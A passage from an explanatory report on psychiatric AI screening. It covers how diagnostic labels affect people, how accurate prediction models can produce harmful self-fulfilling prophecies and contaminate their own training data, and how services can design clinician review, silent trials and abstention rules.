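*Inform and do no harm* (Sandra, Segal and colleagues, 2025) reports a Canadian experiment on the first step in the personal route, from learning about a disorder to believing one has it. The 215 participants were aged 18 to 25 and had no psychiatric diagnosis. The researchers randomised small groups of them to one of three half-hour workshops. The first covered ADHD, using material from popular advocacy organisations. The second added to the ADHD material a ten-minute lesson on the nocebo effect, in which negative expectations cause or worsen symptoms. The third was about sleep and dreams.

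Participants rated the statement "I believe I have ADHD" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the shares who gave a rating of 3 or more:

| Workshop | Before | Straight after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 28% | 58% | 52% |
| ADHD with nocebo lesson | 26% | 41% | 35% |
| Sleep | 29% | 27% | 30% |

Half an hour of ordinary awareness material doubled the share, and most of the increase remained a week later. The nocebo lesson halved the immediate increase, and after a week the group that received it did not differ significantly from the sleep group.

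The 58% includes people who chose 3, the midpoint of the scale, and had stopped ruling out ADHD without believing they had it. Some of those who did believe it may have been right. The researchers excluded people who scored 18 or more on an ADHD screen, but its usual cut-off is 14, and no clinician interviewed the participants. Sandra and colleagues reply that people with more symptoms at the start were no more likely to raise their ratings, which counts against the idea that the workshop mainly helped people with ADHD recognise it.

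The workshop also pushed people towards thinking they had ADHD by ending with a writing exercise about whether they related to the symptoms and whether these might mean they had the disorder. The nocebo group was told to consider other explanations as well, so its lower ratings may partly reflect that instruction. The instruction is less likely to explain the difference a week later.

Participants in the ADHD group did not report more symptoms a week later. In Mertens's terms, they gave the idea credibility and used it to think about themselves, but the prediction did not come true. But a week is short, and the researchers had changed the period their questionnaire covered from the past six months to the past seven days. They also didn't measure whether anyone later sought a diagnosis or treatment.

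A label could also change how much control people think they have over their symptoms. Altmann and colleagues cite a study in which college students who called themselves depressed felt less able to control their symptoms than students with equally severe symptoms who did not. The label may have discouraged them, but students who already felt helpless may also have been more willing to adopt it.

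### How other people read the label

The best-known evidence that diagnostic labels affect how clinicians see patients is now too doubtful to use. Rosenhan (1973), in *On Being Sane in Insane Places*, reported that eight healthy people gained admission to 12 psychiatric hospitals by saying they heard voices with the words "empty", "hollow" and "thud". By his account, they then behaved normally, but the staff never detected them, and they stayed for an average of 19 days. All but one of the admissions led to a diagnosis of schizophrenia, and those patients were discharged as "in remission".

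Rosenhan's pseudopatients took notes openly, and a nurse recorded that one "engages in writing behavior". When another paced a corridor, a nurse asked if he was nervous, and he said he was bored. A case summary described one man's ordinary family history, including a childhood closeness to his mother that later cooled, as a long record of ambivalence. Rosenhan concluded that a psychiatric diagnosis acts on patients, relatives and friends as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

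The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer attacked the study at the time. In *More on Pseudoscience in Science and the Case for Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Spitzer, 1976), he called it "pseudoscience presented as science". The more serious damage came in 2019, when the journalist Susannah Cahalan published *The Great Pretender*, based on Rosenhan's private files. Buchanan, in *Book Review*, sets out what Cahalan found:

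- Hospital records show that Rosenhan, the first pseudopatient, told the admitting psychiatrist that the voices distressed him and had led to suicidal thoughts. The published paper mentions neither.
- Cahalan traced only two other pseudopatients. One had found his stay calming and supportive, and Rosenhan left him out of the final paper.
- Of the three sets of records, only Rosenhan's own contained the phrase "in remission".
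- Rosenhan also described a follow-up in which a hospital expecting pseudopatients wrongly suspected 41 real patients. Cahalan found no evidence that it took place.

*Rosenhan revisited* (Scull, 2023) calls Rosenhan's study a successful fraud. *Pro-psychiatry and psychiatric diagnosis* (2024) is milder, concluding that he "at least exaggerated". Either way, the study can't support a claim that diagnoses persist once given, because the surviving records mostly contradict it.

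Kulwicka and colleagues describe an older experiment in which psychiatrists and psychology students watched recorded interviews with a real psychiatric patient and a paid volunteer. The researchers told some viewers that both interviewees were patients and others that both were students. The label affected the psychology students' ratings of illness for both interviewees, but it affected the psychiatrists' ratings only for the volunteer. A false patient label therefore swayed even the professionals, and a clinic should worry about the same effect when a false flag reaches the next clinician.

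Friends and employers may also start to watch for symptoms. *Consequences of a Diagnostic Label* (Sims, Michaleff and colleagues, 2021), a review of interviews and similar studies, quotes people with bipolar disorder. One said friends treated talking a lot as a possible symptom. Another said a boss telephoned the psychiatrist without permission, partly because of a change in clothes. These people had the condition, but someone wrongly diagnosed would presumably get the same scrutiny.

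### Labels on mild cases

Many people who falsely screen positive for depression have milder symptoms. Altmann and colleagues tested how a diagnostic label changes the way others see such people. In two experiments, with 261 and 684 participants, US adults recruited online read short descriptions of borderline cases and gave ratings on five-point scales. Half of them read a version with an added sentence that gave a diagnosis.

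| Readers' view of the person | Experiment 1: depression, bipolar disorder, anxiety | Experiment 2: post-traumatic stress, obsessive-compulsive and binge eating disorders |
|---|---|---|
| Needs professional treatment | Higher with the label (4.13 against 3.81) | Higher (4.05 against 3.91) |
| Deserves sympathy | Higher (3.43 against 3.15) | No clear difference |
| Deserves allowances at work, school or home | No clear difference | Higher (2.56 against 2.44) |
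| Has problems that will last | Higher (3.11 against 2.74) | No clear difference |
| Has control over the problems | Not measured separately | Lower (3.01 against 3.17) |

The differences were small, and only the first appeared in both experiments. In the first experiment, the bipolar label produced most of the effects, while the depression label only made readers more likely to think the person needed treatment. Readers may already have had a settled view of low mood that the label did little to change. The paralegal's friends might urge her to get treatment without becoming noticeably kinder or more pessimistic.

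Kulwicka and colleagues found that the source of the label matters. They described a woman whose symptoms met the criteria for a depressive episode, and asked 684 people how likely it was that she had depression. When she wondered whether she had depression, the word did not raise their estimates. When a doctor had diagnosed depression, their average estimate was 83 out of 100, compared with 77 when the doctor had diagnosed an unnamed medical condition. But naming depression made people less likely to think she had a medical condition, with an average of 68 instead of 77. A second experiment gave similar results. In a third, the pattern held for a man but not for a woman.

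These readers all judged strangers from written descriptions, whereas a husband or manager knows the person and can draw on much more than a one-word label.

### Did the feared harms appear?

The best test of what happens after an automated result is DISCOVER, a German trial that randomised whether people received their result. Between January 2021 and January 2022, 4,878 people completed the PHQ-9 online. The researchers enrolled 1,178 who scored 10 or more and had no recent diagnosis of depression or treatment for it. A third got no feedback, and a third got a standard message that they had significant depressive symptoms, with advice to see a professional and information about treatment. The rest got a version tailored to their own symptoms and circumstances.

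The feedback did not help. After six months, the average PHQ-9 score had fallen by 3.4 points with no feedback, 3.5 with the standard message and 3.7 with the tailored one. These differences could easily be due to chance. People who received feedback were no more likely to seek help or start treatment.

*Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (2025) examined whether giving people feedback on their screening harmed them. Interviewers telephoned participants two to five days after the screening and assessed the 820 they reached against the DSM criteria. They found no major depression in 306 (37%), whom the researchers counted as false positives. The researchers recorded a "misdiagnosis" if one of these people later reported a diagnosis of depression, and "mistreatment" if one later started an antidepressant or psychotherapy.

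| Outcome, as a share of the whole group | No feedback | Standard feedback | Tailored feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis within six months | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Mistreatment within six months | 8% | 7% | 8% |
| Depression clearly worse at one month | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| Depression clearly worse at six months | 7% | 4% | 5% |
| Suicidal thoughts more frequent at one month | 6% | 12% | 8% |
| Suicidal thoughts more frequent at six months | 9% | 10% | 13% |

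The feared harms did not appear, with one possible exception. Feedback did not detectably increase misdiagnosis, unnecessary treatment or depression, and the findings were similar for people with false-positive results.

The interviews also allow a test, not discussed in the paper, of whether feedback changed how people described their symptoms. They took place after the feedback, so anyone who had begun to reinterpret ordinary tiredness as depression could have told the interviewer. The share who met the criteria was 62% with no feedback, 61% with the standard message and 64% with the tailored one, so feedback made no noticeable difference in those first few days.

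The exception is suicidal thoughts, which at one month had become more frequent in 37 of the 300 people who got the standard message and 20 of the 312 who got none (relative risk 1.92, 95% confidence interval 1.14 to 3.24). The difference had largely gone by six months. Chance could explain it, because the analysis made 16 comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, and nobody has a good explanation of why the standard message would have this effect and the tailored one would not. But a possible 6 extra people in 100 having more frequent suicidal thoughts is too serious to dismiss, so a service that sends automated results should check on people within the first month.

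The null results are also imprecise. After the standard message, the data are compatible with anything from a 41% reduction in misdiagnosis to nearly a tripling. The percentages in the table understate the risk to people with false positive results, because they are shares of everyone interviewed. Of the 306 people with false positives, 35 (11%) reported a diagnosis and 64 (21%) started treatment, at similar rates with and without feedback. Some of these diagnoses and treatments were probably not mistakes, because the question about diagnosis also covered burnout, the treatment may have been for another disorder, and some people may have become depressed after the interview.

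DISCOVER may have found so little because 87% of participants already thought, before the feedback, that they had depression or might have it. A flag is more likely to change the mind of someone who had never considered the possibility. The message also described symptoms and recommended an assessment, which is milder than telling people they have a disorder. Finally, the participants had signed up for a study of stress and well-being, so they may have been less inclined to act on the result than people who seek out a depression test.

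Everyone in the trial answered the PHQ-9, including the group that got no feedback, so comparing the groups can't show whether the questions themselves caused distress. In every group, participants who reported frequent thoughts of death or self-harm saw advice to seek urgent help. A service that left out that advice could have worse results.

### What people gain from a diagnosis

Many people want a diagnosis and feel better for having one. In the review by Sims and colleagues, 71 publications covered the views of people diagnosed with a physical or mental condition. Positive psychological effects were reported in 61% of these publications and negative ones in 72%, which means many reported both. These are shares of publications, not patients, so they can't show which effect is more common.

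The publications often described relief at receiving a diagnosis. People who had struggled to convince doctors or relatives that something was wrong now had a name for it, and some stopped doubting themselves. One woman was relieved that her illness had a name but frightened that it had no cure. Some people joined support groups or found ways to manage their symptoms. About 30% of the publications described helpful changes in behaviour, and 32% described unhelpful or restrictive ones.

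A diagnosis can also bring practical help. An employer may require one before approving leave, and an insurer before paying for therapy. The small increases in sympathy and support for allowances that Altmann and colleagues found are consistent with this. When a screen misses someone with depression, that person may miss out on this support as well as treatment.

A false diagnosis may bring some of the same relief, at least at first. If the paralegal's employer lets her start later in the morning, she will sleep more whether or not she has depression. But a satisfying explanation may stop her and her doctor from looking for another cause, such as an underactive thyroid.

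Access to care also depends on what the service offers after the label. Although German health insurance covers psychotherapy and the DISCOVER feedback included links for booking an appointment, the feedback did not lead more people into treatment. Flagging someone may do more good if the service also schedules a prompt interview instead of only providing a web page.

### When the label comes from software

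Most of this evidence concerns labels in general. The ADHD experiment tested a workshop, the readers in the other experiments judged written cases, and most of the people in Sims and colleagues' review had been diagnosed because of symptoms they already had. DISCOVER comes closest to an AI flag because a computer delivered the result with no clinician present. But the computer only added up nine answers and sent a message the researchers had written in advance. DISCOVER did not test a language model that questions someone for half an hour and then names a disorder.

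A diagnostic label from an AI tool could have a weaker effect than a doctor's. Readers in Kulwicka and colleagues' first experiment took the word "depression" more seriously when it came from a doctor, and some patients may dismiss a chatbot's opinion. The effect could also be stronger. Mertens argues that people find a prediction more convincing when it comes with test results or a probability, and software can easily supply both. A chatbot can also repeat the label every day and use it to explain each new complaint, whereas the DISCOVER participants saw one message once.

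A trial could distinguish between these possibilities by giving people with the same score the same message, randomly attributed to software, a doctor or both. An interviewer who did not know the source would assess them later. The trial should include people who had not suspected that they were ill, because their beliefs could change the most.

Researchers should also test the effects of withdrawing the label. Kulwicka and colleagues cite a study in which people still held stigmatising attitudes towards a labelled person, and wanted to keep their distance, after learning that the label had been retracted. If the paralegal's doctor interviews her and rules out depression, the doctor can correct her record, but the colleagues she has already told may still treat her as someone with depression.

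## How a prediction can confirm itself in the data

If the paralegal's doctor never corrects her record, her false diagnosis becomes part of the data that a developer may later use to test the software or train its successor. Data can also be misleading even when every entry is correct, because a prediction that changes patients' treatment changes what happens to them.

### A harmful model that looks more accurate

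Developers usually check a prediction model's discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model separates people who will have an outcome from people who won't. The usual measure is the AUC. If each person who has the outcome is paired with each person who doesn't, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the model gives the first person the higher probability, with ties counting as half. Calibration is how well the predicted probabilities match what happens. If a model gives a group of people a 45% chance of recovery, about 45% of them should recover.

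Good discrimination after a model goes into use doesn't show that the model helps patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can leave patients worse off while its AUC stays the same or rises.

Suppose a therapy service has 200 patients in two equal groups. With therapy, 60% of group A and 45% of group B recover. Without therapy, 50% and 25% recover. The service has always treated everyone, so a model trained on its records correctly predicts a 60% chance of recovery for group A and 45% for group B. To save money, the service then restricts therapy to patients with a predicted chance above 50%, so group B no longer receives it.

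| | Service treats everyone | Service treats group A only |
|---|---|---|
| Recoveries in group A | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Recoveries in group B | 45 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Average recovery | 52.5% | 42.5% |
| Group A's share of patients who recovered | 57% | 71% |
| Group B's share of patients who did not recover | 58% | 65% |
| AUC | 0.58 | 0.68 |

When a model gives only two different scores, its AUC is the average of the two shares in the rows above. The model discriminates better even though twenty fewer people recover. Group B already had the poorer prospects, and losing therapy widened the gap between the groups.

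The service needed to know which patients would benefit most from therapy, but the model predicted who would recover. Therapy raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in group A and 20 in group B, so if the service could treat only half its patients, it should have chosen group B. Average recovery would then have been 47.5%, but the model's AUC would have dropped to about 0.53, so a manager who compared the two policies by AUC would have picked the worse one.

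Checking calibration would have given a warning here, because the model predicted that 45% of group B would recover and only 25% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is well calibrated on the old records and stays so once it guides treatment, it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A well-calibrated model that improves care must therefore lose some calibration. But harmful models lose calibration too, so the loss does not prove that a model helps.

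### What the theorem assumes

The proof covers a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic, one treatment and one yes-or-no outcome. It rests on three assumptions:

1. Before the model, the service treated everyone or treated nobody.
2. With the model, the service treats one group and not the other, according to whether the predicted probability is above a threshold.
3. The mix of patients stays the same.

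Under these conditions, the AUC cannot fall if treatment raises the probability of the predicted outcome or leaves it unchanged in each group. This holds even if the model ranked patients badly to begin with. Using the model does harm if a group loses a helpful treatment or receives a damaging one as a result.

Only one group's treatment changes, so anyone who knows the old policy can work out from the AUC whether that group gained or lost.

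| Prediction and new rule | Old policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery: treat people likely to recover | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Recovery: treat people likely to recover | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Suicide attempt: treat people at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Suicide attempt: treat people at high risk | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |

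Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer this as a way to check a model that a hospital has already adopted without a proper trial, but they don't recommend it for new models. It would suit few mental health services, because most already treat some patients and not others, and real models use dozens of characteristics. The theorem shows that AUC can rise even when a model causes harm, but it doesn't estimate how often harm occurs. In the paper's simulations, harmful models appeared with ordinary treatment effects, which suggests that the conditions needn't be unusual. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1, about as much as in the therapy example.

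### When prevention looks like error

A prediction can also appear wrong in the data because it led to effective help. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes such a model as a victim of its own success (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025).

A hypothetical suicide model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients. Without extra help, 40 of the flagged patients and 40 of the others would attempt suicide, which gives a sensitivity of 50%, a specificity of 90% and an AUC of 0.70. If staff telephone everyone on the list and prevent half of the attempts in that group, sensitivity drops to 33%, the AUC drops to 0.62, and the share of flags followed by an attempt falls from 4% to 2%. If the calls prevented all 40 attempts, the AUC would be 0.45, worse than guessing. A hospital that then withdrew the model for inaccuracy could expect attempts to rise again.

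Developers can't attribute every poor result to successful prevention. In the Vanderbilt alert trial, the model's predictions implied about 19 attempts, and the records showed none. Prevention is an unlikely explanation, because clinicians who received the passive icon rarely screened anyone, and their patients had no recorded attempts either.

Successful outreach also does not explain why the monthly list from REACH VET, the veterans' programme, included only 3.4 of the 179 patients who died by suicide. Even if outreach had halved deaths among listed veterans, without it the list would have included only about 7 of 182, or 4%. Dent and colleagues found no sign of such an effect. They estimated that suicide rates were 18% higher with the programme at six months and 25% higher at a year, though both estimates are compatible with no difference. Harris and colleagues suggest instead that the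 programme may have failed to reduce suicides partly because the model was inaccurate.

### When the record repeats the flag

The records in the therapy and suicide examples are accurate, since Group B's patients did stay ill and the flagged patients did not attempt suicide. In diagnostic contamination, the patient's condition stays the same but the record becomes wrong. A flag influences a clinician's diagnosis, and a developer later uses that diagnosis as the reference standard. The flag then counts as correct because it matches a diagnosis it helped to produce.

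The cohort of 10,000 adults shows how much this can distort a test. Suppose a developer checked the screen's 2,200 flags against the diagnoses of the same interviewers as before, who accept some flags without judgement:

| Flags accepted without judgement | Recorded diagnoses among the 2,200 | Apparent positive predictive value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 41% | 39% |
| One in three | 1,333 | 61% | 39% |
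| All | 2,200 | 100% | 39% |

The screen is the same in every row. If nobody interviews the 7,800 people the screen did not flag, its apparent sensitivity is also 100%, because the 150 people it missed have no diagnosis in their records.

Mertens's account allows that a flag could make a person depressed. This would not be contamination, because the depression would be real, and an interviewer who didn't know about the flag would find it. If that interviewer found no depression, the record would be wrong.

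### What retraining does

Developers often respond to falling accuracy by retraining a model on newer data. In the therapy example, a retrained model would predict 25% for group B, and 25% would recover. Calibration and discrimination would look fine, and group B would still get no therapy. If a better therapy for group B became available, the records would contain no treated patients from that group to show its benefit. Balcarcel and colleagues give a similar hypothetical case from intensive care. A model predicts 9% survival for some transplant patients, doctors withhold a form of life support from anyone with predicted survival below 10%, the patients die, and the retrained model predicts 0%.

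Retraining can also undo a success. A new version of the suicide model would estimate a 2% risk for patients like those on the list, instead of 4%. If the hospital flagged only people above 3%, these patients would no longer get calls.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with real intensive care records. They assumed that doctors acting on a model's correct warnings prevented 5% of the deaths it had predicted, and that 1% of the patients correctly predicted to live died of neglect. After one round of retraining, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 44% to 27%, a large fall for so few changed outcomes. Some of that fall may be due to the deaths from neglect rather than the prevented deaths.

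Using one model can also distort the data for another. In a second simulation, using a model to prevent kidney injury also prevented some later deaths, which lowered the specificity of a new model for predicting death. A depression tool that led to good treatment could plausibly lower the specificity of a hospital's next model for predicting suicide in the same way.

A model retrained on diagnoses that were influenced by an earlier model's flags learns to imitate the earlier model. If clinicians accepted every flag and diagnosed nobody else, the new training labels would be the same as the old flags.

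### What has been observed in mental health

The closest thing to a harmful self-fulfilling prediction in mental health comes from a trial that did not use AI. The Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial (SPOT) enrolled outpatients in four US health systems who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine depression questionnaire. Researchers randomly assigned them to usual care or to an offer of one of two extra programmes, according to the trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*. Care management did not reduce self-harm, according to the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022). Patients offered online training in dialectical behaviour therapy skills, a method of coping with intense emotion, had a significantly higher risk of self-harm than those in usual care.

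Because the trial was randomised, responding to the warning sign with the offer probably made the feared outcome more common. If an AI model had chosen the patients, this harm could have improved the model's performance figures. In the earlier example, a response that raised attempts among flagged patients from 40 to 50 would also raise the AUC from 0.70 to 0.73.

The best evidence for self-defeating predictions is the fall in recorded suicide attempts after veterans joined the REACH VET list, but it is suggestive at most. McCarthy and colleagues did not randomise anyone, and small differences in trend between the groups remained even in their three-way comparison. Listed veterans also completed slightly more outpatient appointments, which gave staff more chances to record an attempt and could have hidden part of any benefit. Nobody appears to have measured how much the programme lowered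 the model's apparent accuracy.

Researchers have observed the whole process of contamination only outside mental health. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, describes a case reported by Day and colleagues in which an AI system influenced the classifications made by the staff using it. Those classifications entered the retraining data and affected the updated model's apparent performance. In psychiatry, experiments have shown the first step, in which clinicians defer to wrong advice, but no published study seems to have traced a resulting diagnosis into a later model.

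There is good reason to expect predictions to confirm themselves in psychiatric data, because often the only evidence left to re-examine after a diagnosis is the notes of the person who made it. *Scaling injustice*, an essay on dissociative identity disorder, argues that clinicians' disbelief of patients' accounts of trauma is already in the records and that models will reproduce it. *Clinical Model Autophagy* warns that AI-written notes could gradually erase unusual cases from the data used to train later systems. Both papers offer arguments rather than measurements.

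No real case like the therapy example is known in mental health. The example shows what could happen if a service rationed treatment by predicted recovery.

### Ways to measure the loops

Randomised deployment is the best way to find out whether a model changes patients' outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster trials, in which researchers give the model to some clinicians but not others and compare their patients' outcomes. In the therapy example, such a trial would detect the ten-point fall in recovery whatever happened to the AUC. Balcarcel and colleagues caution that these trials are expensive and slow.

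A service can instead give a random group of patients usual care regardless of their scores. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) explains that randomisation is necessary because, if everyone above a threshold gets help, the data contain no untreated high-risk patients, and statistical weighting can't replace them. The untreated group in a randomised trial gives an unbiased AUC, but a less precise one because the group is smaller. Averaging the AUCs from the treated and untreated groups can favour a model that gives its highest scores to people the treatment doesn't help, since they still have the outcome. Chen and colleagues propose reweighting the treated patients to resemble an untreated group, which chose the better model more reliably in their tests.

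A random comparison protects patients better than giving every flagged patient a response that nobody has shown to help, even though withholding help from people at high risk of suicide sounds indefensible. SPOT withheld its skills training from a usual-care group, and without that group nobody would know that the training did harm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) acknowledges that such hold-out groups can be hard to set up. Where the response has proved effective, a service should compare it with another active response. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes a test that varies interventions over a limited number of cases to detect whether predictions are affecting outcomes. A service could rerun this test as conditions change.

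Even in a randomised trial, a model's score can contaminate the outcome data. If the trial counted diagnoses in the records, clinicians who saw the score might diagnose more depression merely because they deferred to it. Independent interviews by assessors who do not see the score would show whether the extra cases were real.

*Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* used a version of this method on a diabetic eye disease screening programme with 736,083 images. Eye specialists who could not see the earlier grades re-examined a random sample of the images on which the algorithm's output differed from the recorded label. The researchers used the errors found in this sample to correct the case counts for the whole programme. In psychiatry, checking only disagreements would miss the main problem, which is that clinicians may defer to a false flag.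 When they do, the record matches the software's output, so assessors also need to check a sample of matching cases.

**Interviews with unflagged people** show what the software misses, but the interviews must be unusually accurate. Suppose the service interviewed 500 of the 7,800 unflagged people in the cohort, chosen at random. About 10 would have depression. An interview with 90% specificity would also wrongly diagnose about 49 of the other 490. Counting every diagnosis as correct would suggest that the screen missed half of all cases, when it really missed 15%. Giving everyone diagnosed a second, independent interview would remove most of this error.

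Marking AI-influenced diagnoses is easy. The record could show whether the clinician had seen a score and which version of the software produced it, and developers could then keep those diagnoses out of test data. But a mark shows only that the clinician saw a flag, not what diagnosis they would have made without it. Discarding the marked cases also introduces bias, because removing the flagged people would eliminate 85% of the cohort's depression cases. Vaid and colleagues tried both marking and removing affected patients in their retraining simulation, and neither restored the lost specificity.

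**Modelling treatment effects** addresses the original error in the therapy example. The model estimates each patient's chance of recovery with therapy and without it, instead of a single probability. It would give 60% and 50% for group A, and 45% and 25% for group B, so the service could see that group B stood to gain more. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that this requires large randomised trials with detailed patient data, or records that capture every important reason why some patients got treatment and others didn't. Psychiatric records rarely capture all these reasons. For example, a therapist's impression of a patient's motivation may determine who gets therapy but never appear in a coded field.

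Trials could supply the data for common outcomes such as recovery from depression. But suicide is so rare that even an average benefit is hard to detect in a trial, and estimating who benefits most would require still more patients.

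## Designing the human decision point

When clinicians confirm flags without really judging them, false diagnoses enter patients' records and then the data used to train later models. A service can prevent much of this by designing the review well, and it has to make the first design choices before the software scores anyone.

### Purpose and local testing

The clinical guide *How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools* advises teams to define a tool's purpose first. A practice could write that its depression screen selects registered adults for an interview, and that it does not close referrals, start treatment or enter diagnoses. Listing these exclusions takes little effort. If the clinic that closed the paralegal's referral because she scored below 15 had written such a document, it would have had to change the document before using the screen that way, and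 someone might have objected.

The purpose should also name the patients and the measure. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* reports on a voice model applied to pregnant patients. On the same recordings from the same patients, the model's AUC was 0.645 against a questionnaire that concentrates on psychological symptoms and 0.510 against the PHQ-8, which also covers physical symptoms that pregnancy can cause. Neither figure is good, but a clinic that saw only the first might think the model had some value as a general depression screen.

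The next step is to test the tool on the hospital's own past records. In *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide*, Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026) applied a tool built on Swedish data to 16,130 people who had come to an Oxford hospital after harming themselves. It ranked their risk fairly well, with a c-index (a measure related to the AUC) of 0.73, but it predicted nearly twice as many suicides within a year as the 106 that occurred. Suicide was less common in Oxford, and the hospital's data lacked one predictor, recent psychiatric medication. Adjusting the formula made the predicted total match the real one. However, the researchers adjusted and checked the formula on the same patients, so a hospital should test the new formula on later patients before relying on it.

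A local test should include whatever the clinic already does. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* compared two models with existing screening. At the sensitivity that existing screening achieved, about 35%, staff would have to evaluate this many people for each one who attempted suicide within 90 days:

| Method | People to evaluate per attempt |
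|---|---|
| Existing screening | 39 |
| Mental Health Research Network model | 50 |
| Vanderbilt model | 172 |

The difference between the first two could be due to chance. The network's model could also find 70% of the attempts, with 123 evaluations for each one found, which existing screening could not do. Replacing the existing screening with the Vanderbilt model at the same sensitivity would have more than quadrupled the work.

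### A silent period

In a silent trial, the software scores real patients as they arrive, but staff don't see the results. *The silent trial* describes testing a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants this way. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the format of the images had changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. The silent trial revealed the problem before clinicians received any of the model's predictions.

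The silent period also gives a mental health service diagnoses from clinicians who haven't seen the tool's scores and so can't be influenced by them. These are probably the last such diagnoses the service will get.

Silent testing also helps clinics plan staffing. Walsh and colleagues used silent data to estimate that their trial at Vanderbilt's neurology clinics would produce about 30 alerts a week, and it produced about 23. But silent results don't always carry over to another department. Walsh and colleagues had recalibrated the model during the hospital-wide silent test, but it still appears to have greatly overestimated the risk in neurology.

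*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the software's outputs against ground truth established in the clinic. There are no formal guidelines for silent trials. Researchers quoted in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) want the trials to become mandatory.

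Measuring the software's accuracy requires interviewing patients to establish who has depression. A practice could interview 100 patients whom the software silently flagged and 100 whom it did not, which would take 150 hours at 45 minutes each. If 39 of the flagged patients had depression, the estimated positive predictive value would be 39%, give or take about 10 percentage points.

If a patient reports suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire, someone must see that answer and respond, even if the model that reads the answers is still being tested.

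### What the clinician and the patient see

The software could show the doctor the name of a disorder, a probability or a summary of symptoms. A name is the quickest to read but the most likely to anchor the doctor's judgment, and it acts as a label if the patient learns of it.

A probability conveys uncertainty better, provided it is calibrated for local patients. It should also be specific to the patient's score. In the cohort of 10,000, 39% of all flags were correct. But in the original PHQ-9 study, only 17% of patients who scored 10 to 14 had major depression, so the paralegal's doctor should see 17% rather than 39%.

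*Risk Alert System to Facilitate Universal Suicide Risk Screening in Emergency Care* (López-Fernández, Rodríguez Valderas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system under development in Catalonia. It will show a patient's suicide risk in words and charts, both as an absolute figure and in comparison with emergency patients of the same age and sex. The absolute figure is essential, since even three times the average risk of a suicide attempt meant only about one in 270 at Vanderbilt.

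For a depression screen, a summary of the patient's answers is the best default because it leaves the conclusion to the clinician, though it takes a minute or two to read. It should include evidence against depression and list what nobody has asked, since Jacobs and colleagues found that a list of relevant facts did not protect clinicians from wrong advice. In *AI and the Future of Psychiatry* (2026), the psychiatrist Christoph Correll suggests that patients answer questions at home, then read the summary and correct it before the clinician sees it. A language model can leave out or invent a symptom, so each line should link to the answer it is based on.

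In the paralegal's case, the doctor's screen might show: "PHQ-9 total 14. Sleep and energy poor; still enjoys usual activities. Not asked: past mania, alcohol, thyroid disease. In the original study, about one in six patients with scores of 10 to 14 had major depression." The message to her could be: "Your answers suggest it would be worth talking to a clinician. They can't show whether you have depression, and many people with similar answers do not." The message should also offer her an appointment, because messages with only advice and links did not get more people into treatment in the German DISCOVER trial.

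The clinicians, patients and carers advising the Catalan project were divided on whether to show patients their predicted suicide risk. Some thought it would engage patients in their care, while others feared patients would see the prediction as fixed. Since these predictions are usually wrong about individuals, a clinician should explain the figure in person rather than have it sent automatically.

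### When the software should abstain

Software can abstain because information is missing or conflicting. Missing information is the simpler problem. Correll's team is developing a system that asks questions, such as whether the patient has ever been manic, and cannot recommend a treatment until it has enough information. Such questions are more useful than a bare "no result" because the clinician learns from them what to do next.

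When the evidence points both ways, developers need a rule for how much uncertainty is too much. One method is conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible answers instead of a single answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that the set contains the true answer with a probability the user chooses. Suppose a practice has a model that scores each patient from 0 to 1 for depression, and chooses 90%:

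1. The practice interviews patients who played no part in training the model, until it has 99 with depression and 99 without.
2. It sorts the 99 patients with depression from the highest score to the lowest and finds the 90th, which is 0.30. "Depression" therefore counts as plausible for any new patient who scores 0.30 or more.
3. It sorts the 99 patients without depression from the lowest score to the highest and finds the 90th, which is 0.55. "No depression" counts as plausible for anyone who scores 0.55 or less.
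4. A new patient who scores 0.70 has one plausible answer, depression, and one who scores 0.10 has the other. For a patient who scores 0.40, both are plausible, so the software abstains.

The practice takes the 90th patient because the rule is to add one to the number of patients and multiply by the chosen probability, and (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses the same rule to decide when the model should abstain. Its method accepts the model's prediction when only one answer is plausible and otherwise picks a human expert, using each expert's past mistakes to judge who suits the case. Few mental health services have enough checked diagnoses to rate their clinicians this way.

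The method guarantees that, on average, at least 90% of new patients with depression will have "depression" among their plausible answers, and likewise for those without it. This holds only if new patients resemble the ones in the first step. It doesn't mean that 90% of the single answers are right. With a model about as accurate as the screen in the cohort of 10,000, the results would be roughly as follows:

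| Plausible answers | Depression | No depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
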